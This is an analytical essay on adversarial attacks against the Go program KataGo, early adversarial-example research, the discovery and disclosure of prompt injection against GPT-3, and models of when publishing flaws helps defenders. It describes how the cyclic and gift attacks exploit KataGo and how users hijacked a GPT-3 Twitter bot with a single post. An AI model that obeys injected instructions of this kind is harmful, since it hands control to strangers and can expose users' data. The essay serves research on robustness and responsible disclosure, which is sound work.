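In the LessWrong discussion, one of the KataGo researchers said that, to the team's knowledge, theirs was the first exploit to win consistently, without repeating fixed sequences of moves, against top programs that used substantial search. This is a narrower claim than saying nobody had exploited the weakness before, because each condition excludes some older exploits.

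The condition about fixed sequences excludes the simple trick of replaying the key moves from a game that a bot lost. It also separates the cyclic attack from the "flying dagger", an extremely complicated opening pattern associated with the professional Mi Yuting. Some of its variations require unusual moves that programs used to miss. An opponent could exploit this only by steering the game into those variations. Wu dealt with the problem by adding a large collection of them to KataGo's training.

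The requirement to beat top programs excludes ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at every step. Beginners learn to check whether the fleeing group will run into a friendly stone or the edge. Programs often got this wrong, even when they examined thousands of positions, because the answer depends on a stone dozens of moves away. KataGo has a hand-written routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. Wang and colleagues note that a programmer can write such a routine only for a flaw that someone has already noticed.

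Other tricks didn't work consistently enough. In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. This occasionally beats a program, but the program usually plays a good move that happens to break the symmetry in time. An OGS poster also remembered a bot that had won many games against other programs with an opening called the Black Hole.

Measured against these, the researchers' claim looks right for the cyclic attack, but it would not have been right for the pass attack, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search.

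| | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone seen the failure? | Yes. Timbers and colleagues described a close relative in 2020 | Yes, in about 2020 or 2021, as Wu recalls |
| Did anyone understand the cause? | Partly. Timbers and colleagues offered a guess | Probably not in any detail |
| Was there a reliable method? | For some other programs, yes | No. This was new in 2022 |
| What did it take? | Little for the cheat on OGS, 68 chips for a day for Timbers and colleagues | A large computing budget to find, then a good player and some game records to repeat |
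| Who knew? | Readers of one research paper and a few people on Go servers | Wu and some others who followed computer Go, but not the researchers |

A weakness is known or fixed only in particular programs, so repairing it in one doesn't rule it out in another. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a professional's game against a newer program built on a different kind of network. The program's makers had trained it without KataGo's special collection of flying dagger positions, and the old weakness seems to have come back.

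The same questions help to separate a variant from a discovery. *Positional adversarial training* describes two further attacks that the researchers found after Wu had trained KataGo on ring positions. One was a retrained version of the cyclic attack, which reached the same failure by a new route. The other, which they call the "gift" attack, exposed a different failure, in which KataGo gives its opponent two stones for no apparent reason.

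### Who discovered adversarial examples?

Almost any finding looks old if the description is general enough. The same KataGo researcher mentioned on LessWrong that some specialists regard the failure of simple self-play to produce unbeatable players as "textbook level material". In that general form, people knew about KataGo's weakness before KataGo existed. By 2019 Wu was writing about unusual shapes, and a year or two later about rings in particular. These descriptions were all true, but none would have enabled a novice to win a game. One useful test of an expert's claim that a finding was already known is whether the older knowledge would have let anyone cause or prevent the failure.

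Researchers have had the same argument about adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The usual history begins in 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks, the layered kind used in modern image recognition, could misidentify a picture after changes almost too small to see. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli call this starting date a misconception and trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get an advertisement past a spam filter and leave it readable.

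Those early filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word. This made it clear why they failed and that an attacker could fool them by changing the words with the largest weights. Many researchers then hoped that more complex, nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the files, and they suggested that the detector's complexity protected it.

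Biggio and Roli thought the attack was the wrong one because it suited linear classifiers. They and their colleagues instead used the classifier's gradient, which shows how its output responds to a small change in each part of the input, to steer inputs towards a wrong answer. This fooled nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks that read handwritten digits. Šrndić and Laskov later used the technique and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. The detectors had been just as weak when the attack success rate was 0.025%, but researchers had lacked a good method for attacking them.

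Szegedy's group was instead trying to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected a meaningful change, such as a different background or a distorted shape, and were surprised to find changes that people could barely detect.

Biggio and Roli are hardly neutral, since they are defending their own 2013 work. But they call the two findings a "parallel discovery" and don't accuse anyone of copying, and their history supports calling the attack only partly new. The general failure had been known for about ten years by 2014, and a gradient method had existed since 2013. The new finding was that leading image-recognition networks failed after changes too small for a person to notice. Computer vision researchers also began to pay attention to a problem that had mostly concerned security specialists.

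That gap between the two groups caused a practical problem. Researchers proposed a defence for deep networks called distillation, and others broke it with an attack they had prepared on a stand-in model. According to Biggio and Roli, this was essentially an idea from their 2013 paper. Designers who knew that paper would have had reason to test distillation against such an attack before relying on it.

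### Who discovered prompt injection?

Prompt injection was known privately for about four months before it became public. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which text from a user made OpenAI's language model GPT-3 abandon the task set by its instructions. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the weakness in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a long-familiar attack in which text typed into a website runs as a command to its database.

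Many readers thought they recognised the problem. Hackaday headlined its 2022 piece *What's Old Is New Again*. In the comments on *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, one reader compared the weakness to macros in Word documents. Another, Clive Robinson, wrote that people had known since the late 1960s that this sort of thing was possible. Robinson argued that computers store instructions and data in the same form, so an attacker who can blur the boundary between them can turn data into instructions.

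Robinson had a point about the cause, but the long history could give false comfort, because the usual fix for this kind of weakness didn't work in the language models of the time. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models. Four days after naming the weakness, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" In April 2023, Willison added a note to the original post saying that the separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models.

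On 23 September, Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, commented under Schneier's post, claiming that he had discovered the weakness first and reported it privately on 3 May. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces what it describes as the first email to OpenAI. It also states that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes and that Preamble sent more examples the next day.

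A few months later, Jose Selvi of the security consultancy NCC Group accepted this order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), crediting Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the public release. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), a retrospective by its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, says that the company originally called the attack "command injection". The company kept the method private because it was so simple and effective.

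Preamble sells protection against prompt injection and filed for patents on defences, so it has a commercial interest in having been first. The dated correspondence makes an early report credible, though it can't rule out that someone else noticed the weakness before May. Preamble's claim to priority is compatible with Goodside's importance, because Preamble apparently told the developer about the weakness before Goodside made it public.

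The answers to the first four questions changed little between May and September. The failure was the same, and causing it still took one typed sentence and no special skill, but far more people knew about it. On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that replied to posts about remote work. Twitter users quickly took control of it, which required only a single post, and made it write whatever they liked (AI Incident Database, *Incident 352*). If Preamble's account is correct, OpenAI had known about the weakness for four months when the startup released the bot.

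### Why the distinction matters to a user

Who first saw a failure usually matters less to an AI system's users than how it can be caused, how much effort that takes and who knows about it. Those things determine how likely somebody is to cause the failure on purpose, so a known failure can become a new danger without any change to the system. KataGo misjudged rings just as badly in 2021 as in late 2022, but in 2021 an opponent who wanted to exploit this would have had to work out how to make KataGo build a ring. By early 2023, a strong amateur could learn how from published games.

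A known weakness can also become more dangerous when the system around it changes. McHugh writes that prompt injection posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, when language models had no access to company databases and couldn't control a computer. The worst result was usually some forbidden text or a wrong label. Developers have since connected models to email, files and other software, so the same failure can now expose a customer's private data.

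Knowing the cause is of some use to users, mainly because it helps them judge whether a repair will last. A hand-written ladder routine removes a well-understood error. If the cause is still a guess, as it was for rings, a repair may cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

Knowledge among experts protects users only if it reaches them in a form they can act on. Someone who checked their games with Leela Zero in 2021 might occasionally have received a confident and badly wrong evaluation of a large ring of stones. Wu knew from tests that Leela Zero made this mistake, and mentioned those tests in the Life in 19x19 thread in February 2023, after a member asked whether only KataGo had the weakness.

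## Did publication put Go players at greater risk, and did repairs remove it?

Publication made KataGo easier to beat on purpose, but most people use it to look for mistakes in finished games. The risk from the ring weakness therefore depended on how people used the program, and it was greatest for those whose bots played strangers for rank. The possible harms were modest in every case: a wrong lesson, a misleading rank or a lost game.

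### People who review their games

A reviewer loads a finished game into KataGo to see which moves lost points. If the game contains a large ring that the opponent could capture, KataGo may rate the ring as safe and mark a good attacking move as a mistake. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, advised players to think of this as a consistent misevaluation, because KataGo overrates a ring whichever colour owns it.

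All this was equally true before the attack became public. Publication didn't make rings more common in games between people, since a human opponent sees the danger and escapes. Wu's estimate that large, vulnerable rings occur in under 0.1% of ordinary games gives an upper limit for someone who reviews 500 games a year:

500 games × 0.001 = 0.5 rings a year

That is fewer than one every two years, and the true figure is probably lower. Wu noted in *Ars Technica article about go* that many rings survive anyway because they have enough liberties or eyes, so KataGo judges them correctly by luck. KataGo's later training also provides indirect evidence that rings are rare. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that putting rings into a few tenths of 1% of training games had dramatically changed KataGo's judgement of many rings within two months. Wu took this as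 a sign that rings had previously been much rarer than that. However, the estimate is based partly on professional games, and amateurs may let rings form more often.

An opponent who has learned the method can try to build a ring in all 500 games. If only 1 attempt in 20 succeeded, the opponent would win 25 games this way, at least fifty times the number of rings expected by chance. Publication led to more deliberate rings but not more accidental ones, so it affected people who run bots but hardly affected people who review games.

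A different weakness mattered more to players who used AI to review their games. One member of the OGS thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* had installed a 15-block version of KataGo in February 2020 and never updated it. (A block is a group of layers in the network, and more blocks make it larger and slower.) The member said it found 95% to 99% of their mistakes with fewer than ten playouts per move, and that they had never come across a position like the ones in the thread. They considered it more reliable than a high-dan amateur, which was all they needed.

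Another member, who liked small networks because they save energy, had asked whether those were getting repairs too. Wu answered that every network smaller than 20 blocks predated all of KataGo's training on blind spots. In practice, Wu said, this mattered most in the opening, where small networks could be very bad at certain sequences that people do play, most notably the flying dagger, for which only the larger networks had received special training. Small networks might also go wrong more often in some unusual ladders and with very large groups. Otherwise, Wu expected them to be fine for players up to the middle amateur dan grades.

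Wu gave no frequency for these openings. But if they came up in just 1 game in 100, the same reviewer would see five such games a year, ten times the upper limit for rings. The opponent wouldn't need to know about the weakness, because people play these openings for ordinary reasons.

The satisfied user was poorly placed to notice either problem, because someone who relies on a program to find their mistakes can't count the ones that both of them miss. The figure of 95% to 99% shows that the user was happy with the program, but it is weak evidence of the program's accuracy.

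The Go teacher Nate Morse described a more general hazard in an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*. Morse thinks AI has changed weaker players most by making them believe that every position has an answer, and that they are far too confident in a move if KataGo agrees with it. Publication may have reduced this overconfidence a little. One poster on OGS wrote that the ring attack put a new perspective on "the trust we put in their results", referring to Go programs in general.

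### People who play rated games against bots

After publication, a player who wanted to gain rank by beating bots could copy a trick instead of having to find one, as the cheat on OGS who made a bot pass early had done. Gaining rank this way harms other players in the rating system, but not the person playing the bot or an honest player who enjoys losing to it.

Suppose a 5-kyu player reaches 1 dan by repeatedly trapping a bot. Their next human opponents get a mismatched game. The bot's rank also drops below its real strength, so an honest player who loses to it loses more rating points than they should. Both errors shrink as the player and the bot play more ordinary games, so lasting damage to a server's ratings would require many people to use the trick, or a few to keep using it.

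Some people used the strategy. After the news of Kellin Pelrine's victories, someone posted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that "People seems to employ the strategy on Foxy", referring to Fox, an online server where professionals play against strong bots. Another poster predicted that the ratings would soon be a mess. Later, someone mentioned a win against the bots at AI Sensei, a game review service, and asked whether anybody had done the same on OGS.

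These posts are evidence that players outside the research team tried the attack. They don't establish how often it worked or whether it raised anyone's rank. Nobody in the thread compared ranks before and after publication, so rank inflation remained a prediction there. A server could test it by looking for accounts that did much better against bots than expected from their results against people.

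### Servers and the owners of bots

Removing dead stones before the count protected servers against the pass attack but not the cyclic attack. An operator worried about ranks could exclude games against bots from players' ranks, or press the bots' owners to update them.

Bot owners were the most directly exposed, because their bots accepted games from strangers who could now look up how to win, and each loss lowered the bot's rank. The clearest documented case is Pelrine's run of wins against the strongest bot on KGS. In mid-February 2023, about two months after work on the repair began, the KataGo bots there were presumably still running without it.

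Publication also warned owners, who would have had no reason to look for a new network if they hadn't heard about the attack. The warning seems to have worked quickly in one case. Soon after the post about AI Sensei's bots, someone replied "fixed!" in the OGS thread but didn't explain what had changed.

### Entrants in computer tournaments

Programs had shared the ring weakness for years without exploiting it against each other, because none had learned to aim for it. After publication, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* wondered whether somebody would enter an adversary in the next AI championship "just to mess with opponents".

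Another poster thought this would be useful. Championships had always attracted bots that played mirror Go. These bots never won but rarely came last, and a program that couldn't beat them didn't deserve the title. An adversary would be a similar "guard dog". It would lose most of its games because its strategy is bad, and beat only programs with the blind spot.

A strong program that could also trap rings would have been a greater threat to the other entrants, because it could have won with or without the trick. Nobody in the thread reported such a program. A third poster doubted that the trick would still work by the next championship, because KataGo now needed only about 5,000 playouts in positions where it had previously needed millions, if it solved them at all.

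The publicity also helped developers. Wu posted a set of ring positions that anyone could download and test on KataGo or another program. Before that, a developer who hadn't heard about rings would have had little reason to test for them.

### How Wu trained KataGo on rings

The attack supplied training examples for the repair. Wu explained in *Ars Technica article about go* that natural examples were hard to find and that the adversary made examples much easier to generate.

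From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's training games began from a handwritten position with a ring already on the board, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the researchers behind the original attacks. Online players kept finding ring shapes that the first set didn't cover. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of 1%.

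KataGo first improved in positions just before the capture, and each new network could then use that knowledge to evaluate slightly earlier positions. In one position that a member posted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the probability assigned to the correct move before any search rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. This matters because KataGo first examines the moves its network rates highest, and may never examine one rated very low.

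About 21 networks into the training, KataGo had learned a lot about simple rings, but Wu saw only the first hint that it was learning about rings with larger eyes attached. In February 2023, Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the latest network was "probably still quite exploitable" by an opponent who took care to settle the outcome many moves before the capture.

The training also caused a new error for a time. Wu tested successive networks on rings that should have lived, where KataGo should have given the owner at least a 90% chance of winning. But the estimates were "all over the place", and many had dipped partway through the training because the network had over-learned that rings die. If a reviewer updated promptly, KataGo could have underrated a living ring, whereas before it had overrated dying ones.

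### New attacks on the repaired program

The training reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, its win rate rose again to 92%, with only a slight variation on the old strategy. This further training took 8% as much computing as the defence had.

More search lowered such win rates, so the fairest comparison holds search constant. The following table compares four of KataGo's official networks this way, each against a cyclic adversary trained to beat it. The last column gives the adversary's training compute in days on one high-end graphics processor, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

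| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's training, in processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 3,671 |

The repaired networks did better than the original, but there is no sign that another year of training on rings made KataGo steadily safer. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse either, because the adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training. At 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network lost 27% of its games and the May 2024 network lost 56%.

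The May 2024 result is more troubling because Wu had prepared for it. The researchers had told Wu about their attacks on the December network, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from those attacks to KataGo's training. The team then trained another adversary, which won by building a bigger, more oblong ring. Someone who already has one working attack can develop the next with far less computation. The team started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, so it needed only about 293 additional processor-days (3,671 − 3,378).

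The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, also worked on the December network. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which a rule called superko forbids. The adversary arranges the position so that the two stones bring a dead group back to life. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but became much less effective with more search.

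Few people would spend hundreds of processor-days to gain rank on a Go server, so for bot owners, the more relevant threat is a person who copies an attack by hand. The repairs seem to have made this harder. Before them, a 5-kyu player had managed to beat a lightly searching KataGo bot. On the repaired December 2023 network, only Pelrine's attempts are on record, in *Positional adversarial training*, and they went as follows:

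- The gift attack worked when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine could set up the right positions, but KataGo didn't offer the gift.
- The first retrained cyclic attack worked at 512 visits, after more than 20 failures. Pelrine had to disguise the decisive threat as an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere.
- The bigger ring worked at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

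Pelrine is a strong amateur who had studied these attacks for well over a year, so a casual player would probably have done worse. However, the third result suggests that retraining an adversary can sometimes produce an attack that is easier for people to copy than the last one.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Soon after the repairs began, a poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested automating them by having a new adversary look for the next weakness each time KataGo learned to handle an attack. Someone else liked the idea but worried about how much computing it would take. Tseng and colleagues tried essentially this approach, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo.

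In each round, the researchers trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it beat the new KataGo or used up its training budget. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. That was a far larger share of adversarial training than Wu had used, and it required no handwritten positions. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against.

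The ninth adversary, trained after the final repair, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much computing as the whole defence. The team also trained a fresh adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defence's computing. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A bot that searches lightly, as one on a home computer may have to, would have gained much less from this defence than one that searches heavily.

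The poster who worried about computing had a point. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original won 66% of its games against the version repaired nine times, with both using 4,096 visits. Someone reviewing games with the repaired version would have given up accuracy in every game for protection against a shape they might meet once in several years.

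### A different kind of network

Wu suggested that the ring error came from KataGo's convolutional design. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board to each other directly. They trained it entirely by self-play, as Wu had trained KataGo. With 32,768 visits, it reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

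The program had the ring weakness too. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the adversary is a novice-level player that had never played the program before. A retrained version of the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The researchers concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and that self-play training or deep learning in general is a more likely one. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network, but it does not clearly show that the type of network makes no difference. Their transformer had received under 3% as much training as the 2022 KataGo, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. They also cite another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which resisted ring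 positions better but was still vulnerable.

### Wu's reading of the results

Wu, who commented on a draft of this work, later offered the interpretation that it makes little sense to treat each new ring attack as a separate discovery. Ring positions can differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how large the eye is, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. These differences combine to produce an enormous number of cases. An adversary finds one or two that work by chance and has no reason to look for the others.

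Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but they come up constantly in KataGo's self-play. Wu thinks too little of what KataGo learns from them carries over to rings, which are too rare for it to learn separately. This leaves many errors, some in positions that people find simple. It would also explain why the repaired networks kept losing to new versions of the same attack, since Wu's training covered some of the cases and the next adversary found others.

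Wu regards the gift attack as a different kind of error. It involves only two or three moves, so search fixes it more easily. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions didn't change, even though the rule decides who wins. In nearly all positions, the choice of superko rule makes no difference, and similar shapes occur in real games where the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network has over-generalised from those games.

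This interpretation fits with a more hopeful finding in the same experiments. Tseng and colleagues found that defending KataGo against any one fixed attack took little effort compared with mounting an attack. Such a defense helps a bot owner against someone who copies moves from an old published game, but not against an opponent who can search for a new attack. The team also set a stricter standard, that a program should never lose through a blunder that an ordinary player would reliably avoid. None of the programs met it, because they lost to attacks that an amateur can defend against virtually every time.

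### KataGo since 2024

There is much less evidence about KataGo's newer networks. The notes for KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), released in May, list many software repairs but no test against the ring or gift attacks, and the notes for the preceding year's releases list no such test either. One of those releases, from October 2025, added an experimental option for people reviewing games. With this option on, if a reviewer steps forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, KataGo becomes far more likely to find that move when the reviewer steps back. This could help somebody who already suspects an error about a ring, but the option is off by default.

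KataGo has become stronger, and in April 2026 its training site announced a very strong new network from outside contributors. But the site rates networks by their games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings can't show whether the weakness involving rings remains. If all the networks share that weakness and none exploits it, it won't affect their ratings.

In August 2026, KataGo's developers released a transformer network of their own. About a week later, AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched to the new network. It promised "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gave no results for rings. The failure of Tseng's earlier transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem, but it is only weak evidence that the new network will fail, because Tseng's program was much less developed.

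People who know the program well give different impressions. Morse told Lantz that the ring trick no longer works against current versions of KataGo, because its developers trained it on the positions it got wrong. Morse fully expects other weaknesses to exist, but thinks that most would be harder for people to understand and that training would soon remove any that became known. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. Both may be right, since the moves that worked in 2022 could fail every time while the program still misjudges some other ring.

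Even a complete repair would help only the people whose software includes it. AI Sensei's customers got the new network without doing anything, because the service runs KataGo on its own servers. People who run KataGo at home have to update both the program and the network, a separate file that stores the training on rings. The program may come bundled with other software. KaTrain, a free review program, included KataGo's May 2026 version in its next release. Someone who installs the newest program but keeps a network from February 2020 will still get the old evaluations of rings and the flying dagger.

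## When does publication raise risk, and when does it lower it?

When the KataGo attacks became public, they showed strangers how to beat a bot and alerted its owner that it needed a better network. Most disclosures help both attackers and defenders in this way, and since the early 2000s lawyers, economists and security researchers have tried to work out when they help defenders more.

### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

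Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, disputed two sayings about secrecy in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a mailing list devoted to full disclosure. Swire argued that programmers are often wrong to say there is no security through obscurity, and that soldiers are often wrong to say loose lips sink ships.

An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains why with the example of a homeowner who digs a pit across a path and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who sees or hears about it will walk around the pit. Secrecy therefore works much better against a first attack than against repeated ones. The homeowner can restore the surprise by moving the pit between attacks, but the maker of a popular program can't easily do the same,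 because attackers can test their own copies as often as they like and tell each other what they find.

Anyone could download KataGo and play it for as long as they wanted, so by this reasoning its blind spots would have been hard to keep secret. But the researchers needed about six years' worth of processor time to find the cyclic attack, and few people who wanted to win a game of Go would have paid for that.

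Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the 2004 article, in which Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish, so that outsiders can improve the defence | Public domain: publication changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell selected defenders | Military: keep it secret |

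Using the table requires estimating what attackers already know. Swire compared the open-source view to the theory that share prices already reflect all information, public and private. If attackers are that well informed, publication teaches them nothing. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, replied that attackers need to know only enough to proceed, not everything. He also thought it was hard to tell how well the underground trade in flaws worked, and that defenders who underestimated what attackers learn would make bad decisions. Swire agreed that what attackers learn was often hard to estimate.

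*Security by Obscurity*, a response from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, shifted the question to which secrets are safe to rely on. A randomly generated key is a good secret because its owner can replace it and calculate how hard it is to guess. The developer of an AI model, however, may need months to remove a weakness, and nobody can calculate when someone else will find it. That is a reason not to rely on silence for long, but it doesn't show that immediate publication would be safer.

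### Would an attacker have found it anyway?

Rescorla's paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, compares two ways a software flaw can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw and tells the developer, who publishes a description and a fix on the same day. Attacks begin then and continue while owners are slow to update. In the second, a criminal finds the flaw first and exploits it privately, perhaps with a few associates, until somebody notices. The developer then publishes a fix, and public attacks follow as before.

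Let C_pub be the cost of the public attacks, C_priv the cost of the private ones, and p the probability that an attacker rediscovers a flaw that its first finder kept quiet about. A researcher who discloses the flaw brings about C_pub for certain. If the researcher says nothing, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, in which case users suffer both costs. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if:

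p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks would cost £100,000 and private attacks another £25,000, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 80% (100,000 ÷ 125,000).

Rescorla thought this condition was hard to meet. Slow updating made C_pub large, and C_priv was probably small because an attacker who used a flaw widely would eventually hit a closely monitored computer. Rescorla also found little sign that years of searching were reducing the number of flaws left to find, which suggested that two people would seldom find the same one.

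Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, keeping flaws secret would postpone the harm, and people generally prefer a loss later to the same loss now. Rescorla calculated that if society discounts future losses by 3% a year, discovery by a criminal would have to cause losses about 12% larger than discovery by a researcher for disclosure to be worthwhile.

Rescorla applied his argument to routine reports of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. The argument therefore gives little reason not to publish prompt injection in 2022, then a new kind of flaw. He also treated separately the flaws that attackers were already exploiting, since disclosing them brings an immediate benefit.

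In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), a mailing-list thread about the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected to the assumption that people find flaws more or less at random. He wrote that experience suggested the bugs one person found were often the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment gave several reasons why different people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When someone describes a new kind of flaw, many people start looking for it in the same popular products. In Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, about 8% of the flaws with a credited finder had at least two independent finders.

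Ozment concluded that rediscovery was too common to ignore, and that this supported pressing developers to repair flaws quickly. The first conclusion is sound, but under Rescorla's inequality, an 8% chance of rediscovery is far too low to justify disclosure unless private attacks do at least 11.5 times as much damage as public ones. However, the 8% covers only rediscoveries reported to Microsoft before it released a repair. It leaves out criminals, who don't report their finds, and anyone who would have found the flaw later.

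Rescorla's comparison also leaves out the choice of how long to wait before publishing. Ozment describes a model by Arora and colleagues in which neither immediate publication nor permanent silence is best for society, and developers without a deadline take too long to repair flaws. In another model, by Cavusoglu and colleagues, the best deadline depends on the danger, the users and the difficulty of the repair. When several developers share a flaw, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will repair it. People who find weaknesses in language models often face this problem.

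*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) lists the conditions for such a delay to protect users. Attackers must not already know the flaw, and the developer must repair it before attackers rediscover it. Users must then be able to install the repair before attackers can work out the flaw by studying the repair.

AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that with AI's help, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers have the same kind of help. Silvanovich also considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its fix appears. Even a hint about a flaw may be enough for AI to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents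 found one "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

Finders have responded by shortening their deadlines. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Project Zero will cut the 90 days it gives developers to 60 from February 2027 and to 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. In Rescorla's terms, AI has raised p, which favours disclosure, but it has also raised C_pub wherever owners update slowly, so the case for faster repair is clearer than the case for publishing more.

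### Are AI findings different from software flaws?

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that was usual for software flaws.

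In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected that people on both sides of the debate were borrowing from computer security without checking whether its lessons applied. They proposed judging a publication by how much it adds to the abilities of attackers and defenders. For attackers, this depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps them most when they have enough skill to use a method but not enough to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The amateurs who copied the cyclic attack from published games were in this zone.

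How much publication helps defenders depends largely on whether a good remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. With ordinary software, a developer can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically, and Shevlane and Dafoe assume that the fix removes the flaw completely.

They contrast this with master-key locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher described how someone with the key to one door could work out the master key for a whole building. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

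Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI findings to be more like the locks, because AI can exploit the ways people deal with each other. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe also thought many potential attackers lacked the expertise to make such discoveries themselves. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

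This claim was about people using AI as a weapon, and most of their examples don't involve flaws in AI systems. An appendix suggests that the framework could also apply to defective technology, where a key remedy is to fix the technology itself. Their prediction is partly right when applied to AI weaknesses in this way.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, 2025). This is because a language model, unlike a database, just predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from the material it is reading. OpenAI has also called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reported.

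However, remedies are easier to distribute for models that run on the developer's own servers. Gizmodo reported that, in the same statement, OpenAI was optimistic that responding quickly to new attacks would keep reducing the real-world risk.

It is also hard to generalise about what attackers would have found without help. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that software flaws are easier to find than scientific results, so attackers are more likely to know about them already. Prompt injection was easier still to find, because it took only one typed sentence, and at least two people seem to have found it independently within four months. The cyclic attack was much harder to find.

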